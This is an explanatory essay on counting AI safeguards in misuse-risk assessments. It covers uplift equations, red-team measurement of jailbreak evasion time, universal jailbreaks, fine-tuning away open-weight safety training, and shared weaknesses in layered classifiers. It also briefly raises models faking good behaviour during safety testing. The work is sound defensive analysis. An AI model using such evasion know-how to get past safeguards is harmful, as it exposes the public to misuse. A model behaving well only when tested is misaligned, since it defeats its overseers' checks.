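# How AI risk assessments should count safety mitigations and their failures, for closed models and for open-weight releases

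## What a risk model is and where mitigations enter it

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely a model is to contribute to serious harm and how large that harm would be. Developers write these assessments before releasing a model, and governments and outside testers also write or check them. Most large commercial models come with measures against misuse, so the assessor has to estimate how much those measures reduce the risk. The risk estimate will be too high if the assessor ignores them and too low if the assessor assumes they work as intended. The reduction also depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen requests, ban users and repair faults. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these protections.

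On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one language model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The previous pair, from June, were also one model with different safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage, and explained that a weaker model would answer queries on some topics in its place.

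Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same capabilities but pose different risks, and neither is obviously riskier. A criminal using Mythos 5.1 would meet fewer obstacles than one using Fable 5.1, but far fewer criminals are likely to pass the vetting for Mythos 5.1. Comparing the overall risks requires a risk model that accounts for both differences.

### Risk as a product of three factors

A risk model is an explicit, step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm, with an estimate of likelihood and severity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition, and that a risk model in finance is a mathematical object, while people who work on AI risk put less weight on numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) emphasizes detailed scenarios that break a path to harm into measurable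 steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls for both, first mapping the causal path and then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain why a test of capability cannot do this work alone. Most companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. Capability is only the source of the risk, and a capability score leaves out who the attackers are, whom they attack and by what route. Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the frequency with which someone sets a harmful sequence of events in motion, times the probability that the sequence runs to its end, times the harm that results. For misuse this gives

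R = N × p × H

where N is the number of attempts per year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, H the average harm per success and R the expected harm per year. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use the same three factors. They let p rise with the time an attacker invests, so that their middle factor becomes an average over more and less patient attackers.

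In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer's model could help criminals break into companies' computers and extort money. If the public can use the model without safeguards, criminals make 100 attempts a year with it, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. Two attempts a year then succeed on average, and the expected harm is $100 million a year. Safeguards that cut the success rate to 0.4% reduce the expected harm to $20 million. If the developer instead drops the safeguards and serves only vetted customers, among whom criminals make 5 attempts a year, the success rate returns to 2% but the expected harm is only $5 million. The vetted product without safeguards is therefore safer than the public product with them, as long as fewer than 20 criminal attempts a year get through the vetting.

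The formula depends on how an attempt is defined. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt when a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. An assessor who counted every account that ever sent a suspicious request would get a much larger N and a much smaller p. Either definition can work, but the result is meaningless unless N and p use the same one. The definitions are easy to mix because a developer's logs record suspicious requests, while its experts tend to think about determined attackers.

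An assessor can split each factor further. Murray and colleagues split N into the number of actors and the attempts each makes in a year, since AI might draw new people into crime and might also let existing criminals work faster. They split p into the steps an attack requires. If an attacker must complete every step, p is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the steps before it. A mitigation that halves one of those chances then halves p, provided the attacker can't get around it. Finer steps are easier to estimate and show where a mitigation would help most. But experts who estimate steps separately may each have a different attack in mind, and the combined figure then doesn't describe any single attack. Murray and colleagues also avoid steps that repeat an obstacle already counted, and the same caution applies to mitigations. A ban that delays an attacker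 by a week should lower p once, whether the assessor lists it under bans or under identity checks.

Each product gives the risk from one scenario, and the total risk is the sum over scenarios. For cyberattacks alone, the classifications that Murray and colleagues use yield 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and they model a small selection of these. Any scenario that the selection doesn't represent adds zero to the total.

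The numbers come largely from expert judgement, because there are few data on harm traceable directly to AI. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for ranges instead of single values and run simulations that turn the ranges into a distribution of possible losses. To check the process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the check covered only one reviewer and three false numbers, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the true value.

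### Unmitigated and residual risk

A mitigation is any measure meant to lower the likelihood or severity of harm. Technical mitigations, such as training a model to refuse or running a program that screens requests, are called safeguards. Organisational measures, such as identity checks, incident response and control of access to the weights, rely on people and procedures. The unmitigated risk is the risk the model would pose without its safeguards, and the residual risk is what remains after counting the mitigations at their real strength. In the invented example, these are $100 million and $20 million a year. The marginal risk is a separate figure that measures how much a release adds to what people could already do without it.

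To estimate the unmitigated risk, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse. Clymer and colleagues define their "pre-mitigation" assistant as one that its developer has trained to answer every request. Anthropic builds a similar "helpful-only" version. It used an earlier snapshot of that version for several of its biological and chemical tests of the September model, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, which Anthropic judged too little to affect its conclusions. Mythos 5.1 is a less certain substitute, because one passage of the system card describes it as having no safeguards, while the summary says it has "more permissive safeguards". If the summary is right, a test on Mythos 5.1 could somewhat underestimate the unmitigated risk wherever a safeguard is still active.

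The distinction also separates two kinds of argument for releasing a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts an "inability" case, which holds that the model lacks the dangerous capability, with a case that rests on mitigations. An inability case is a claim about unmitigated risk and does not depend on whether anyone can get past the safeguards, while a case that rests on mitigations is a claim about residual risk and fails if they fail. Anthropic makes the second kind of case for known chemical and biological weapons. It cannot say with full confidence whether its model could significantly help people with basic technical training make them, and it treats the model as if it could. It then lists its protections, including real-time classifiers, a bounty for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights, and concludes that the remaining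 catastrophic risk is "low, but still not negligible". The company adds that where such protections are already in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves its conclusion dependent on the protections.

### Which factor a mitigation changes

AI can help attackers increase each of the three factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the effect "volume uplift" when attackers can launch more attacks, "efficacy uplift" when more of the attacks succeed, and "target uplift" when larger and better defended victims come within reach. Mitigations are meant to reduce these effects, but whether they can depends on how the model is released.

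A closed model's weights, its trained parameters, stay with the developer or with hosts it has chosen, and everyone else sends requests to a service and receives answers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes some arrangements in between. A developer can release components in stages and watch for trouble before widening access, give the weights only to vetted researchers, or keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) through the service. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places such arrangements on a gradient and concludes that the risk of malicious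 use rises with access. That conclusion rests on working groups, interviews and a survey, so it reflects informed opinion and doesn't estimate how fast the risk rises. For the calculation, the sharpest change comes when the weights leave the developer's control. A vetted researcher with a copy of the weights can use the model without going through the developer's servers, while even a vetted customer of Mythos 5.1 has to go through Anthropic's.

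| Mitigation | Who operates it | Factor it changes | Does it still work on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer, before release | Chance of success | Only until someone trains it away |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer or host | Chance of success | No, the user need not run them |
| Account bans | Developer or host | Chance of success, and attempts through deterrence | No, there is no account |
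| Identity checks | Developer or host | Attempts, and chance of success where they make bans stick | No |
| Monitoring of use | Developer or host | Attempts and chance of success | No, unless the copy runs on a host that monitors |
| Patching of weaknesses | Developer | Chance of success | No, old copies stay as they were |
| Filtering of training data | Developer, before training | Chance of success | Partly, since later training can fill the gap |
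| Weight security | Developer and its hosts | Chance of success, by keeping unprotected copies from attackers | No, publication leaves nothing to guard |
| Licence terms | Developer and courts | Attempts | In law yes, though enforcement is hard |
| Defences in society | Governments, companies, infrastructure operators | Chance of success and harm | Yes |

Most of the developer's measures lower the attacker's chance of success by slowing the attacker down. In the hypothetical deployment that Clymer and colleagues describe, classifiers block and log harmful requests, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to open a new account. The developer retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly found weaknesses. How much time these measures add, and how that changes p, has to be measured, and Clymer and colleagues address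 this with what they call an uplift model. Defences in society, by contrast, reduce the harm from a successful attempt, or make success less likely whether or not the attacker uses an AI model. If the companies in the invented example kept better backups and each success cost $25 million instead of $50 million, the expected harm would halve for every version of the model, including one that criminals had downloaded.

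Refusal training and data filtering are the only safeguards in the table that stay with a model when its weights are released, and neither is permanent. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the 2024 report, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, while keeping its performance. The chapter says that weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release "may work", but that the technical understanding of such measures was limited. It also quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which warned that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. This shows that outsiders can extend a model to a new field soon after release, but not that the result was dangerous.

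### How the question arose

The question took its present form in the 2024 debate over open weights. An executive order of October 2023 had directed the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The order's definition covered such models even if the developer had added safeguards against unsafe use, so in effect it classified them by their unmitigated capabilities. NTIA, an agency of the department, asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report in July. The report noted that once weights are published, users can adapt the model beyond the developer's intentions and run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw the weights nor see how people use them. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended that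 the government monitor the risks. Part of NTIA's reasoning is now out of date. It held that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. On that view, there was little unmitigated risk in that field for safeguards to reduce. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its own models as able to give significant help with chemical and biological weapons. Developers in that position test a model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test its models, some using a version with harmlessness training, some a version without it, and some both.

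## Estimating how much risk remains behind a closed model's safeguards

Testing a model with and without its safeguards shows how much harder they make it to get harmful answers. To work out how much harm the safeguards prevent, an assessor also needs to know how much time the model would save an attacker and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could measure the effort needed to get past its safeguards and convert it into expected harm per year. They present the result as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

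The procedure follows five steps from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs three of the six researchers. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, then lists the safeguards it will use and gathers evidence that they work. Next it plans how to reassess them, since new ways around them will appear, and finally it judges whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient. Outsiders should collect or review some of the evidence. The safeguards can include system safeguards, such as refusal training, which stop people with access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, such as identity checks, which keep those people off the system; and maintenance safeguards, such as patching, which keep the others effective. The principles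 do not cover theft of the weights, so a developer could satisfy them while an unprotected copy of the model was in circulation.

A developer that follows these steps still has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. Clymer and colleagues, for example, measure time. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible way to make these decisions, and says other developers may face different threats or need stricter thresholds.

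### Measuring evasion time

Evasion time is the time a user must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. To measure it, experts on the threat write a set of requests like those a real attacker would make, covering each stage of one path to harm in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards do not see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it. Some realistic requests are too dangerous to give to testers, so the developer may substitute milder ones. It must then show that it trained the safeguards as thoroughly on the original topic as on the substitutes, because otherwise the test would overstate how well they work. Where a category of harm has many routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those,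 they probably can't get help with the others.

A red team, a group of people rewarded for getting past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Some are contractors who earn a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and others are members of the public who are paid only when they succeed. None should own shares in the developer, because shareholders profit when the model goes on sale. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. Testers may try the requests in any order and use anything a novice attacker could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would.

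These rules are meant to make the measured time shorter than a typical attacker would need, so that errors overstate the risk, and they do this for attackers who work alone. After release, though, far more people will look for weaknesses, many of them with no harmful purpose. If one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of phrasing requests that gets answers as useful as those of a model without safeguards, the average attacker's skill hardly matters, and the red team's average becomes a poor guide to evasion time.

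The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards. In the main design, testers do not know the correct answer and may submit up to once every five minutes. A more realistic design would penalise wrong submissions, because a novice who acts on false information loses time. This would lengthen evasion times and so lower the estimate of risk. In a more cautious design, the developer tells testers the correct answer beforehand, so they can see at once where the model has gone wrong. Evasion times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rules.

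The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who were really banned would spend much of their time opening new accounts and little of it looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the system only tells testers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds a fixed amount of time to their score for each ban. A second red team estimates that amount by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods, which the testers cannot try. In an invented example, a request set takes 12 weeks of searching and triggers nine bans, and each new account takes two weeks to obtain. The bans then account for 18 of the 30 weeks of total evasion time, so an error in the smaller test, which relies partly on judgement, can outweigh an error in the main one.

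Patching also complicates the test, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could work through the whole request set before the next daily update. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the test system update after three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. They cite an expert judgement that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, and they call the change conservative. That is doubtful, because someone who gets twenty answers in one day can still use them months later. The faster updates would then make the safeguards look stronger in the test than they are in actual use.

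Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests answered. The developer combines these curves and extends them beyond the test period. If testers work for a few weeks and the risk estimate depends on what attackers achieve in thirty weeks, the estimate relies heavily on this extension. The researchers therefore prefer testing that continues throughout deployment, with some testers working for months.

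### Turning evasion time into yearly harm

Sometimes the measured time settles the matter without further calculation. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model's answers would save, an attacker gains nothing by using the model. For cases in between, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, a set of equations for how much harm an AI assistant adds. It compares three situations: no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation) and an assistant with them ("post"). In slightly simplified notation, and with each integral running from zero to infinity, the equations are:

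(1) U = R(post) − R(none)

(2) R(none) = a × D × ∫ p(t | none) f(t) dt

(3) R(post) = a × D × ∫ p(t | post) f(t) dt

(4) p(r/Q + E(r) | post) = p(r/Q | pre)

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the uplift, the expected yearly harm that the assistant adds, and R is the expected yearly harm in each situation.
- a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D the expected damage from a successful one.
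- t is the time an attacker puts into an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of that time across attackers. It describes how long people persist before they stop.
- p(t | none), p(t | pre) and p(t | post) are the chances that an attempt of length t succeeds in each of the three situations.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unsafeguarded assistant, and r is the number made so far.
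- E(r) is the evasion time for r requests.

The integrals average the chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. Equation 4 moves the success curve to the right to account for the delay that safeguards cause. An attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests of an unsafeguarded model, and r/Q plus the evasion time to reach the same point when safeguards are in place. Equation 2, as printed, uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. It should use the paper's separate curve for success without AI, because the equation describes a world with no assistant.

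Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help experts estimate Q and p(t | pre), and the experts supply the remaining quantities from their own judgement.

A second invented example, separate from the extortion case above, shows how the parts fit together. Attackers make 10 attempts a year, and each success causes 100 units of harm. An attempt has no chance of success until the attacker has spent enough weeks on it, and after that the chance is one half. Attackers' persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 weeks, so the share who persist for at least s weeks is e^(−s/20). The yearly harm is then

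10 × 100 × ½ × e^(−s/20) = 500 × e^(−s/20)

where s is the number of weeks that success requires. Without AI, s is 100. An unsafeguarded model cuts it to 40. Safeguards add 30 weeks of evasion time and raise it to 70. If a novice makes five requests a week, 40 weeks of work involve 200 requests, and 30 weeks of evasion come to about one day per request.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers who persist that long | Harm per year | Harm added by the model |
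|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 100 | 0.7% | 3.4 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 40 | 13.5% | 67.7 | 64.3 |
| Model with safeguards | 70 | 3.0% | 15.1 | 11.7 |

The safeguards reduce the added harm from 64.3 units to 11.7, or by about 82%, because most attackers give up before week 70. An attacker who gets past the safeguards still finishes 30 weeks sooner than one without AI. With the printed version of equation 2, the uplift would be minus 52.6 units, wrongly implying that releasing the model greatly reduces harm.

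The result depends heavily on how long attackers persist, and there is little data on that. If attackers persisted for 10 weeks on average, the same safeguards would remove 95% of the added harm. At 40 weeks, they would remove 68%, and the yearly harm with safeguards in place would be 86.9 units. The evasion time would be 30 weeks in all three cases, so a developer that reported only its red team's results would give the same number for very different levels of risk.

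Variation between attackers also affects the estimate. Suppose half of them need 10 weeks to get past the safeguards and half need 50. The average is still 30, but the yearly harm is 23.3 units instead of 15.1, because the faster half add far more harm than the slower half avoid. An assessor should therefore calculate the harm for each tester's curve and average the results, rather than average the curves first. A mistake in the test of bans would have a similar effect. If attackers needed one week instead of two to get a new account, the evasion time would fall to 21 weeks and the yearly harm would rise to 23.7 units.

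This model also limits how much safeguards can achieve. Once evasion takes 60 weeks, success takes 100 weeks with or without the assistant, and the uplift is zero. Beyond that point, Equation 4 would make the uplift negative. This could be right if attackers wasted months on an assistant that never helped them, but a cautious assessor would assume that they go back to working without it.

Finally, the developer compares the estimate with a threshold of acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues sometimes state their central claim as a limit on the risk the assistant poses and sometimes as a limit on how much it increases risk. In the invented example, with a threshold of 13 units, the developer could release the assistant if the threshold applied to the added harm of 11.7, but not if it applied to the total of 15.1.

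### A sudden universal jailbreak

The estimate can change suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer in the safety case therefore commits to releasing the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, testing the safeguards continually after release, and correcting the deployment within one month of learning that the risk is on course to exceed the threshold. It can do this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The developer also offers rewards for reported jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

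Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment many times to test whether a month is short enough. Attempts start at random dates, and each attacker's chance of success grows at the slow rate that safeguards allow. At a chosen moment the safeguards fail completely. Each attempt then continues from the point where an attacker with an unsafeguarded model would have had the same chance of success, and that chance grows faster from there. The yearly risk rises quickly and levels off at a higher value. With the paper's parameters, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month has two months to spare.

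The delay exists because dangerous projects take time. In the invented example, yearly harm would eventually rise from 15.1 to 67.7 units, but a novice who began on the day of the jailbreak would still need 40 weeks. People who had started earlier would finish sooner. The three months follow from illustrative parameters and do not describe an actual model. The researchers also call the one-month limit arbitrary. That month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so a jailbreak that circulated privately for more than two months before then would leave no margin.

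The simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. People who had given up might well try again once they heard of it, and the risk would then cross the threshold earlier than simulated. The published pseudo-code also appears to count an attacker's progress before the jailbreak twice. This smaller problem would make the simulated risk rise too soon, so if the run behind the three-month figure used the same code, the true delay under those parameters is somewhat longer.

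### Where the six assumptions break down

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that the errors overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

The hardest cases are harms that need little time or few requests. The calculation is based on the assumptions that nobody causes large-scale harm in under two weeks, and that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. Both assumptions suit a long laboratory project, and several passages of the safety case refer to pathogens, although the method is supposed to work for any kind of harm. Suppose instead that an attacker using an AI model without safeguards could reach a 50% chance of success within 4 weeks, after only a handful of requests, and that evading the safeguards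 to get those requests answered took one week. With everything else as in the invented example, the yearly harm would be 409 units without safeguards and 389 with them, so the safeguards would remove about 5% of the added harm.

This is because, when persistence is exponential, each week an attacker spends evading safeguards cuts the harm by the same proportion, here about 5%. Those weeks add up over a long project that needs hundreds of answers, but not over a short one. A one-month response would not help with the short project either, since the attacker would finish before the developer acted. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast attacks to future work. For such harms, a developer would have to show that its safeguards almost never fail, which is a much stronger claim than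 that they slow attackers down.

The model also uses the same number of attempts and the same damage per success with and without the assistant, so AI can affect risk in the model only by changing how much time an attempt needs. If the assistant in the invented example encouraged twice as many people to try, the harm with safeguards would be 30.2 units and the added harm 26.8, more than double the earlier figure. A cautious developer can enter a higher number of attempts for the world with the assistant, but then needs evidence of how many people the assistant might attract, which no test of safeguards provides.

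Expected yearly harm is the sum of the expected harm from each attempt, so assuming that attempts are independent doesn't change it, provided that each attempt's chance of success is right. If successes tend to come together, however, a year with several disasters is more likely, which matters for the worst case. Dependence also tends to occur when attackers share methods, which lowers evasion time for everyone.

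Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests of the safeguarded assistant, in the same order, as they would of an unsafeguarded one. Real attackers could skip the requests that take the most time and look for those answers elsewhere. The formula counts the full evasion time for every request, but attackers would spend that time only when finding the answer elsewhere took longer. This makes the estimate of risk too low. To correct it, experts would have to say how long each answer takes to find without the assistant.

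The safety case also depends on two assumptions outside the uplift model. The first is that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices with little money. If it also helped skilled or well-funded groups, their attempts would need a separate calculation. The second is that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. The researchers argued in 2025 that AI models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to make that argument again for each more capable model.

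Clymer and colleagues call their equations a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. They also warn that stacking cautious assumptions can produce false alarms and burden developers needlessly. The invented example supports both points because it shows which quantities matter most, and changing one of them within a plausible range changes the answer several-fold.

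### Asking experts for the answer directly

Since experts supply most of the inputs to the uplift model, an assessor could also ask them for the final probability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical levels of AI capability and for several sets of mitigations.

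The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in addition, developers had to keep the weights of their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Based on these medians, the mitigations together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%.

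The 89% does not measure what model safeguards achieve, because the reported 0.4% applies to those safeguards and the screening of DNA orders together. Screening would obstruct an attacker whether or not AI had helped, and might also have lowered the risk that existed before AI. The closed-weight requirement is part of the same package, so the survey cannot show how much the safeguards would achieve if a comparable open-weight model were available. The participants gave estimates assuming the measures were in place and did not measure the strength of any safeguard, so a developer whose safeguards can be bypassed in an afternoon can't claim the same reduction.

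The experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median expert estimated that the annual risk would reach 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the median forecast then implied a fivefold increase in risk.

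A later experiment gave reason to doubt that conclusion. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant.

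The trial provides some of the direct evidence that the uplift model lacks. It compares how often novices succeed within a fixed time without AI and with largely unsafeguarded AI, which is what p(t | none) and p(t | pre) are supposed to describe. For these tasks and models the two values were about the same, so safeguards would have had little added risk to remove. But the percentages correspond to only about five successful people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Completing three tasks also falls far short of causing an epidemic. And the models are more than a year old, which limits how far the result applies to models released in 2026.

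Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual share. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. Experts in this survey overestimated how much AI would help a beginner at the bench, while experts in the other survey expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a difficult written test. An uplift model that takes its success curves from expert judgement could therefore be wrong in either direction.

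After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts supposing a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so forecasters thought a fivefold higher success rate would roughly double the risk. One reason the risk rose less than the success rate may be that their definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which safeguards against misuse are not designed to prevent.

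### Modelling cyberattacks step by step

The forecasts give a single probability, but a Bayesian network also shows which obstacles produce it. Such a network is a set of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that lead to it, so a late stage of an attack can depend on the success of an earlier one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine types of cyberattack. For each type, the researchers first use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the yearly damage with little or no use of AI. They divide the attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework of attackers' tactics and techniques.

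The calculation measures an AI's ability by its scores on two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts estimate how many attackers would use an AI with a given score, how often they would attack, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. Nine cybersecurity specialists did this for one of the nine attack types, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and one human specialist checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

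For seven of the nine attack types, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage above the level without AI. A hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task in the two sets raised it significantly further. All four factors contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the nine types. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues holds the number of attempts and the damage per success constant, so if the cyber estimates are even roughly right, a developer that used it for cyberattacks without changing those two values would underestimate the risk, even if it had measured evasion time carefully.

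The estimates are not precise enough to replace that measurement. The human specialists disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the test tasks became harder. The simulated experts estimated lower total risk than the human specialists did, and this gap also widened with difficulty. Figures based on the simulated experts may therefore be too low for the most capable models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

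*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* criticises company frameworks for triggering mitigations without measuring how much those mitigations reduce risk. However, none of the six steps in its own method measures safeguards either. The method relies on benchmark scores, which describe what a model can do when it cooperates fully, so the calculation in effect assumes full cooperation with every attacker. The result is an estimate of risk before safeguards. To estimate residual risk, an assessor would have to add a measure of how much the safeguards reduce it.

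An assessor could add a variable for safeguards at each step, giving the chance that an attacker gets the needed help within the time available. These variables would probably be most useful at the steps where, according to the risk models, AI helps most, which are gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that a Bayesian network can incorporate new evidence from red-team exercises and incidents, so the developer could update the variables whenever testers found a weakness. The same paper warns that large networks are difficult to compute, and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated values for their many parameters. Safeguard variables would add to both problems. The assessor also could not treat them as independent, since a single jailbreak might work at every step.

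## Why several safeguards can fail at once

Developers of closed models usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests before the model answers, screen answers before the user sees them, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. In this approach, called defence in depth, one layer may stop an attack that another misses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident research in which a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

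Layers of safeguards reduce risk, but an assessor can easily overestimate the reduction. The usual mistake is to measure how often each layer fails and multiply the failure rates.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. This holds only if an attack that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. But an attack that hides its purpose unusually well will probably do better against every layer.

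Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event or weakness that defeats several protections at once. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the nuclear company General Atomic, introduced a simple way to account for it in the mid-1970s, when he was studying backup safety systems in reactors. Two backup pumps are worth less than they seem if the same flood can disable both. His beta-factor model divides each component's failures into a fraction β, which has a shared cause and disables every component together, and a remainder that is independent:

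Q(system) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

where Q is the failure probability of each component and n the number of components. If a tenth of each layer's failures in the invented system have a shared cause, then Q is 0.1, β is 0.1 and n is 3. The system misses 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%, of attacks, which is eleven times the figure for independent layers.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Missed by three layers | Missed by four layers |
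|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 30% | 3.03% | 3.00% |

When β is 10%, adding a fourth layer hardly helps, because almost all the remaining failures come from the shared cause. Halving β would cut the failure rate for three layers to 0.59%. A developer would then gain more from adding a layer that works differently than from adding another layer of the same kind.

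The model is cruder for AI than for pumps. It assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, when it might defeat only two of the three. Engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but AI developers have no comparable records. AI safeguards, unlike pumps, also face attackers who keep trying. If each of 100 different attacks has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If each has a 1.07% chance, that rises to 66%. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it, so the miss rate for that person's later requests is close to 100%, whatever the average was.

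### Where AI safeguards share weaknesses

Developers often train different safeguards on the same data. Sharma and colleagues trained their input and output classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from a single set of written rules, which they call a constitution. If the rules leave out a dangerous topic, both classifiers will probably miss it. In the first prototype, the classifiers and the model they protected were also both built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shared original training could cause the model and the classifiers to misinterpret the same request.

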